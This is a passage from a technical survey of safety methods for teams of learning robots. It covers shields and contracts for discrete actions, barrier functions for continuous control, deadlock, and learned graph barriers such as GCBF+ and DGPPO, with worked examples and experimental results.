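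The shields also simplify learning. A car no longer has to learn about crashes from behind, so its situation depends only on the cars in front. Brorholt and colleagues therefore train the cars one at a time, starting at the front. The resulting policies may not be best for the team, because each car minimises its own cost.

The cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. Shielded cars that chose at random had a cost of 71,871, and the trained ones reached 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. Brorholt and colleagues also trained unshielded cars using MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, with a penalty for every unsafe step. Most of these runs ended with much higher costs, but the best policy reached 16,854, or about 19 metres per gap, by accepting some risk of a crash. It is unknown how much of the shielded cars' extra cost over this best policy comes from using separate shields, because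 a joint shield for ten cars was too large to compute.

In the second test, ten chemical production units passed material to one another and had to avoid overflowing or leaving customers without supplies. A unit could be guaranteed not to run empty only if the units upstream had the same guarantee. Given these guarantees, the shields took less than a second to compute. The separately trained, shielded policies had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy.

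The designer has to supply the promises and their order. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art", although in both tests they followed naturally from the safety rule.

### Promises that depend on each other

Some teams have no valid order in which to make their guarantees. Suppose several robots drive in one direction around a ring-shaped corridor, and each must guarantee that it will not hit the robot in front. As with the cars, a robot can guarantee this only if the robot behind does not hit it. Every robot in the ring has another behind it, so none can make its guarantee first.

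Adalat and colleagues deal with such cases by checking all the promises together. A *contract* gives each robot one promise, written in temporal logic. It is valid if the promises jointly imply the team's safety rule and the robots can keep them from the start. To check that they can, an algorithm finds the winning region much as it does for one robot, except that the allowed joint actions must take the form of separate masks. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states and repeats

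$$W_{k+1} = \{\, x : x \text{ breaks no promise, and } T(x,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for all } a \in R^1 \times \dots \times R^n \,\},$$

where $R^1,\dots,R^n$ can be any non-empty masks, one for each robot, and may differ from state to state. The state $x$ includes the progress of every promise, and $T(x,a)$ is the set of states that can follow joint action $a$. The algorithm stops when the set no longer shrinks. If the starting state is still in it, the contract is valid.

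This avoids the circular argument because the proof proceeds by induction over time steps rather than from robot to robot. If no robots in the ring have collided so far, and all of them choose from their masks, none will collide at the next step.

Many contracts may be valid. At the doorway, one makes robot 2 wait and another makes robot 1 wait. Adalat and colleagues check many candidates before training and keep the valid ones. During training, the robots use each contract for several runs and record the average return, then favour contracts with high recent returns or few trials. At the doorway, this should lead them to the contract worth 10 instead of the one worth 6. The robots never change contracts during a run.

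The best safe policy is available only if some contract in the collection allows it, and there is no proof that the selection procedure will find that contract. A promise can depend on the situation, though. For example, robot 2 could promise to wait only when robot 1 has an urgent package, if robot 2 can observe this.

In one of the six tests, two robots stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third drives through to a goal. The third robot must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, its mask has to allow for the others leaving their plates, so the robot must stay out of the doorways and cannot reach the goal. If the other two promise to stay on their plates, it can go through.

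In two further tests, a warehouse queue and a routing task, ordinary separate masks could not satisfy the safety rule. In the remaining three, where they could, contracts raised the reward closer to that of a centrally controlled team with a joint shield. Each result comes from only three training runs.

The search takes a lot of computation. In the test with a line of cars, the algorithm examined 12,001 candidates and found 22 valid contracts. Each check also uses the state of the whole team, so it has the same problem with size as the joint shield. The tests had only two or three learning robots. The line of cars had two learners, speeds of up to 2 metres per second and gaps of up to 20 metres, whereas Brorholt and colleagues had nine learners, speeds of up to 20 metres per second and gaps of up to 200 metres. Contracts allow more kinds of cooperation than ordered promises, but they have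 so far been tested only on much smaller teams.

### Robots that observe different things

In a hospital, one robot may see a trolley that a wall hides from another. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note that earlier shields for teams required all robots to observe the same information, a requirement most real tasks do not meet. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues require somewhat less, since each robot must be able to work out its own mask from what it has observed, but not the other robots' masks.

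*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) describes how to build shields for robots that observe only part of the grid and cannot communicate. The designer specifies which sequences of team states are safe, and software turns this specification into a joint shield. Like the shield for one robot with a limited view, each robot's own shield then keeps a list of possible states, but these are states of the joint shield. It allows only actions that are in the robot's mask for every listed state.

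In an extreme example, two robots observe nothing, so a shield that depends only on the current observation would have the same input at every step. But the robots' starting positions are known, so the designer can specify a safe sequence of three moves, and each shield only has to count the steps. The robots pass each other and reach their targets safely.

Yang and Yoshida tested less restricted shields on small grids with many obstacles. The robots chose at random from their allowed actions. The table shows the results for the most permissive shield on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles.

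| Robots | How far each can see | Runs in which a shield fails | Runs in which all reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | Nothing | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41.4% | 25.6% |

No run with a shield included a collision, while unshielded pairs collided in 72.7% of runs and groups of three in 96.9%. But a shield could still fail, meaning that it had no action it could guarantee to be safe. Even staying put can be unsafe if another robot may be about to move into the same cell. A real robot would still have to do something then, so the absence of collisions is less reassuring for three robots that can see one cell than for two. A more cautious shield never failed, but it usually kept the robots still, and all of them reached their targets in only about 5% of runs with two robots and 1% with three.

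### Lost messages and broken promises

A joint shield depends on every robot receiving its command. Suppose two robots drive along a corridor in neighbouring cells, and the shield lets both advance because the front robot will free its cell. If the front robot misses its command and stops, the rear robot hits it. The designer can add missed commands to the model, but the rear robot then has to wait until the front one has moved, which slows the line.

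Shields without communication need no messages during a run, so lost messages can't affect them then, but the robots still need messages between runs to agree on which contract to use. Suppose the team at the doorway changes from the contract in which robot 1 waits to the one in which robot 2 waits, and robot 2 misses the message. Each robot now relies on the other to wait, and both masks allow entering, so the robots may collide even though each follows a valid contract. The theorem of Adalat and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that all robots use the same contract throughout a run.

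A robot may also break its promise, for example if its brakes fail or its shield has a software fault. Suppose the promises are in a fixed order and car 5 stops obeying its shield but still moves within the limits of the model. Cars 1 to 4 keep their guarantees because they never relied on car 5, and only cars 5 and above lose theirs. When all promises depend on one another, a single forbidden action can take the whole team out of the winning region, where the masks are undefined. If each of 50 robots breaks a promise in one shift out of 1,000, independently of the others, this could happen in about 5% of shifts.

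A mask that is safe whatever the other robot does avoids this weakness, but it reduces the reward at the doorway from 10 to 0. A compromise would be to allow each promise a small probability of failure and limit the total risk, as probabilistic shields do for a single robot. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic promises to future work.

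## Barrier functions for several robots

Masks and contracts apply to robots that choose from a list of actions. For continuous commands, each robot can have its own safety filter, but a filter designed to avoid a wall may fail when the obstacle is another robot.

Suppose two delivery robots drive straight at each other in a narrow corridor and are 1.5 m apart, with the same speed (2 m/s) and braking limit (2 m/s²) as in the wall example. Each robot's filter treats the other robot as a fixed obstacle and calculates a margin of 0.5 m, as before. But each robot needs 1 m to stop, so together they need 2 m. Even if both brake fully now, they collide while each is still moving at 1 m/s.

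### A barrier for each pair

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, define a barrier function for every pair of robots, based on their relative position and velocity. For a head-on approach, let $D$ be the gap minus any required safety distance, $w$ the closing speed, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the robots' maximum braking. If both brake fully, they need a gap of $w^2/2(a_1+a_2)$. Solving for $w$ gives the highest safe closing speed, and the barrier function is the difference between this and the actual one:

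$$h = \sqrt{2(a_1+a_2)D} - w.$$

At 1.5 m the highest safe closing speed is 3.46 m/s and the robots are closing at 4 m/s, so $h = -0.54$. If the robots approach at an angle, $w$ includes only the part of their relative velocity that brings them closer.

The barrier condition again limits how fast $h$ may fall, here with $\gamma h^3$ in place of $\alpha h$. The gap shrinks at rate $w$, and the closing speed falls at rate $u_1+u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the braking commands. The condition $dh/dt \ge -\gamma h^3$ therefore becomes

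$$u_1 + u_2 \;\ge\; b, \qquad b = \frac{(a_1+a_2)\,w}{\sqrt{2(a_1+a_2)D}} - \gamma h^3.$$

This condition is linear in the commands, so a quadratic program can still find the nearest safe commands. With $\gamma = 1$ and a gap of 3 m, the two robots' combined braking must be at least 2.54 m/s².

A central computer could divide this braking in any way. To let the robots decide separately, Wang and colleagues give each a share in proportion to its braking limit:

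$$u_1 \ge \frac{a_1}{a_1+a_2}\,b, \qquad u_2 \ge \frac{a_2}{a_1+a_2}\,b.$$

Two identical robots must each brake at 1.27 m/s². If robot 1 could brake at 3 m/s² and a heavily loaded robot 2 at only 1 m/s², their shares would be 1.90 and 0.63 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, $b$ equals $a_1+a_2$, so the shares would be 3 and 1 m/s², each robot's maximum braking. Equal shares would require 2 m/s² from the loaded robot, twice its limit.

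Each robot can ignore others outside a certain radius. With the delivery robots' limits and $\gamma = 1$, the paper's formula gives a radius of 4.5 m plus the safety distance. For 100 robots, one step of the central program took 238 ms on a laptop, while the decentralised version took 8 ms. However, the decentralised version slows the robots down. When 20 simulated robots swapped places across a circle, its filters intervened earlier, and the published snapshots suggest that the task took about five times as long.

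### Relying on the other robot

The divided constraint requires each robot to measure the other's relative position and velocity, and to know how hard the other can brake. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) compares three ways to divide the constraint. Two require each robot to know its neighbour's braking limit in advance, and the third is designed for robots that have to estimate it from their own measurements.

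Each robot also relies on the other to do its share, much as shielded robots rely on each other's promises. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which presents a learned barrier for teams, notes that guaranteeing one agent's safety requires its neighbours' cooperation.

Suppose the two delivery robots are 2 m apart, which is just enough if both brake. If only robot 1 brakes, they collide after about 0.6 seconds at a closing speed of 2.8 m/s. The gap that robot 1 needs depends on what it assumes about robot 2:

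| Assumption about robot 2 | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| It stands still | 1 m |
| It brakes at up to 2 m/s² | 2 m |
| It keeps coming at 2 m/s | 4 m, with clear space behind robot 1 |

In the last case robot 1 has to stop and then reverse, reaching 2 m/s. Wang and colleagues use this calculation for uncooperative moving obstacles, assuming constant velocity. Applying it to every robot would remove the need for cooperation, but the robots would stay twice as far apart, and robot 1 would still be trapped if a trolley stood behind it.

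### Constraints with no common solution

With three robots, every pair can pass its test even when a collision is already unavoidable. Suppose robot 2 stands still in the corridor while robots 1 and 3 approach it from opposite sides at 2 m/s, each 0.6 m away. Either pair alone could avoid a collision. For example, if robot 1 braked while robot 2 drove away from it, the gap between them would shrink by only 0.5 m. The filter requires robot 2 to accelerate away from robot 1 at 1.82 m/s² or more, and away from robot 3 at the same rate in the opposite direction. Robot 2 cannot do both, and robots 1 and 3 each need 1 m to stop, which is more than the 0.6 m they have.

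Wang and colleagues avoid such states with a stricter barrier, which keeps each pair far enough apart for both robots to brake to a stop. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot brakes fully and waits until there is one. In the example, this barrier would have kept robots 1 and 3 at least 1 m from robot 2 at their current speed.

The stricter barrier requires more space between robots. When two robots drive one behind the other at 2 m/s, their closing speed is zero, so the original barrier requires only the safety distance between them, while the stricter one requires 1 m more. In a simulation with two robots, the filter intervened for 5.4 seconds with the stricter barrier and 4.5 seconds with the original. A relaxed version, which lets the optimiser loosen the barrier condition for a penalty, intervened for only 2.9 seconds, but it does not guarantee that a solution exists.

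Another remedy is to let the program violate the barrier condition by some amount, called the *slack*. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) proves that its method's slack stays below a fixed bound, and enlarges the safety margin to compensate. A higher penalty on slack cannot remove the part caused by the limit on braking.

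### Deadlock

If both delivery robots brake in time, they stop face to face. Each still has a goal beyond the other, so its original controller keeps commanding it to drive forward, its filter keeps replacing that command with zero, and neither robot moves again. At each moment, the filter selects only the safe command closest to the controller's command, and standing still may be closer to "drive forward" than the detour that would let both robots pass.

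Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deadlock by the shape of the set of allowed commands, which is a polygon for a robot on a plane:

- If the zero command lies on an edge of the polygon, one neighbour is blocking the robot. The remedy is to add a small push to the left to the original command.
- If it lies at a corner, two neighbours are blocking the robot. The remedy is to relax the constraint on the left and tighten the one on the right.
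- If the polygon has no room to spare, the robot has to wait.

All robots use the same side, so they circle each other clockwise. If each chose a side at random, they might keep blocking each other.

The accompanying proof shows only that the next command is not zero. The robots may still move without making progress, which is called *livelock*. In a corridor too narrow for two robots, a push to the left does not help, and one robot has to reverse.

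Later methods are designed to act before the robots stop. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator function to decide when a deadlock needs resolving. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) adjusts the robots' velocities and proves that a suitable adjustment exists if no two robots have the same velocity. Two stopped robots both have velocity zero, so the theorem does not cover them.

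Rostomyan and colleagues instead build right of way into the filter, using a matrix that specifies how much each robot yields to each of the others. They derive conditions on this matrix and on the original controller that rule out deadlock. A hospital could use the matrix to favour a robot carrying an urgent package, but so far they have tested the method only in simulation.

### Learning a barrier on a graph

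The pairwise formula assumes that a robot can accelerate in any direction, which a drone or a car cannot do. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) train neural networks to represent both the barrier and the policy. The input is a graph whose nodes are robots, their goals, and the points where a robot's laser scanner hits an obstacle. Edges connect each robot to its goal and to everything within its sensing radius, and carry data such as relative position and velocity. Each node is labelled by type, because a neighbouring robot, unlike an obstacle, will help to avoid a collision.

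For each robot, the network encodes every neighbour separately, weights the results by importance and adds them up. A final layer turns the sum into a single value $h$. A second network with the same structure produces the command.

Training minimises a sum of four penalties for each robot:

$$\eta_1 \sum \big[\epsilon - \dot h - \alpha h\big]_+ + \sum_{\text{safe}} \big[\epsilon - h\big]_+ + \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \big[\epsilon + h\big]_+ + \eta_2 \sum \|u - u_{QP}\|.$$

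Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, $\epsilon$ is a small margin, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are weights. The first term penalises states where $h$ falls too fast. The next two terms push $h$ above zero in safe states and below zero in unsafe ones. The last term pulls the robot's command $u$ towards $u_{QP}$, the solution of a quadratic program for the whole team. This program runs only during training, so the robots need not exchange commands after training.

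The algorithm labels a state safe if simulating the current policy for another 32 steps (in most tests) leads to no collision. It labels a state that already contains a collision unsafe, and leaves all others unlabelled. Simulating ahead matters for robots with momentum, because the two delivery robots at 1.5 m have not collided yet but must not count as safe. The safety rate dropped when the simulation ran for only four steps.

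### Why eight robots can train a thousand

The network sums over a robot's neighbours, so it accepts any number of them, and a robot in a large fleet still observes only those nearby. Zhang and colleagues also prove that one such barrier can keep a team of any size safe. The proof requires a neighbour's influence to fade to zero at the sensing radius, so that $h$ does not jump when a robot comes into range. It also requires the barrier condition to hold for every robot in every state, given all the robots' actual commands.

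The theorem holds only if the barrier is correct, but training checks the barrier only on samples. Zhang and colleagues say that it is difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally that the learned networks always keep the system safe. The proof also assumes that the robots follow the same policy as in training, so it doesn't cover a faulty robot or one from another manufacturer.

The evidence for the learned barrier is therefore experimental. Zhang and colleagues trained it with eight robots and tested it with up to 1,024, averaging each result over 96 runs. The *safety rate* is the share of robots that never collide, and the *success rate* is the share that also reach their goals.

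More than 98% of robots succeeded among 128 obstacles, both in teams of 256 and in teams of 1,024. These tests used simple models of motion and gave larger teams more space. The results were worse when Zhang and colleagues kept the area fixed and added robots. They report a safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000 robots, so about 200 robots could have collided in a run. For the more complicated models of motion, they report a success rate above 55%.

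| Method | Collisions in crowded tests | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | Fewest overall | Fell as crowding increased, probably because of deadlocks |
| InforMARL, reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | Many more as crowding increased | Nearly 100% |
| Divided pairwise barriers, cautious setting | About as few as GCBF+ | Low |
| Divided pairwise barriers, less cautious setting | More, because commands reached the motors' limits | Higher than with the cautious setting |

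Zhang and colleagues also tested pairwise barriers with full braking as a fallback. Nearly all robots stayed safe, but few reached their goals. The researchers suspect the simulator's time steps caused the remaining collisions. Another possible cause is the barrier formula. The paper gives the original one for closing speed, but the 2017 proof for the braking fallback uses the stricter barrier.

### Trials on real robots

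Wang and colleagues tested their decentralised filters on eight small wheeled Khepera robots, using controllers designed to make them cross paths in a confined space. All eight swapped places without a collision. Five Kheperas also drove in formation between fixed obstacles. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a shared laboratory that filters commands from remote users in the same way, and shows ten robots swapping places.

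In tests of GCBF+, six Crazyflie drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision. Even if the trials were independent, the true chance of a collision per trial could be almost 9% at 95% confidence. Six drones also succeeded in all eight trials with large fixed obstacles. In other demonstrations, drones landed on moving ground robots and avoided an obstacle that a person was moving.

These drone trials did not test fully independent robots. A laptop calculated the commands from the drones' position estimates, and the laser readings were simulated because the drones carry no scanner. The networks were trained with a simple motion model, and the drones' own controllers followed the resulting path.

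### Learning without equations of motion

GCBF+ needs equations of motion and a controller that can already reach the goal. DGPPO removes both requirements and learns the task by reinforcement learning (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025, *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*).

It obtains a barrier from the current policy, much as Ames and colleagues obtain one for a single robot from an evasive manoeuvre. The barrier is the smallest clearance the robots will ever have if they keep following this policy. A network can learn this value from simulated runs, without equations of motion.

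The algorithm then improves the policy by lowering the task cost where the barrier condition holds and reducing the violation where it fails. Because it counts only violations, a large margin in one state cannot cancel out a violation in another, as it could under a limit on the average. In simulation, DGPPO had a safety rate near 100% with the same settings for every task. This rate is again a measurement rather than a guarantee, since the learned clearance may be wrong.

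Both methods learn from simulated collisions and do not protect real robots during training. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a policy with DGPPO in simulation, then transfers it to real drones that carry a load together.

Deadlock still limits the use of learned barriers. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ to carry out plans for large teams, but leaves obstacles out of its tests of team size because GCBF+ can deadlock around them.
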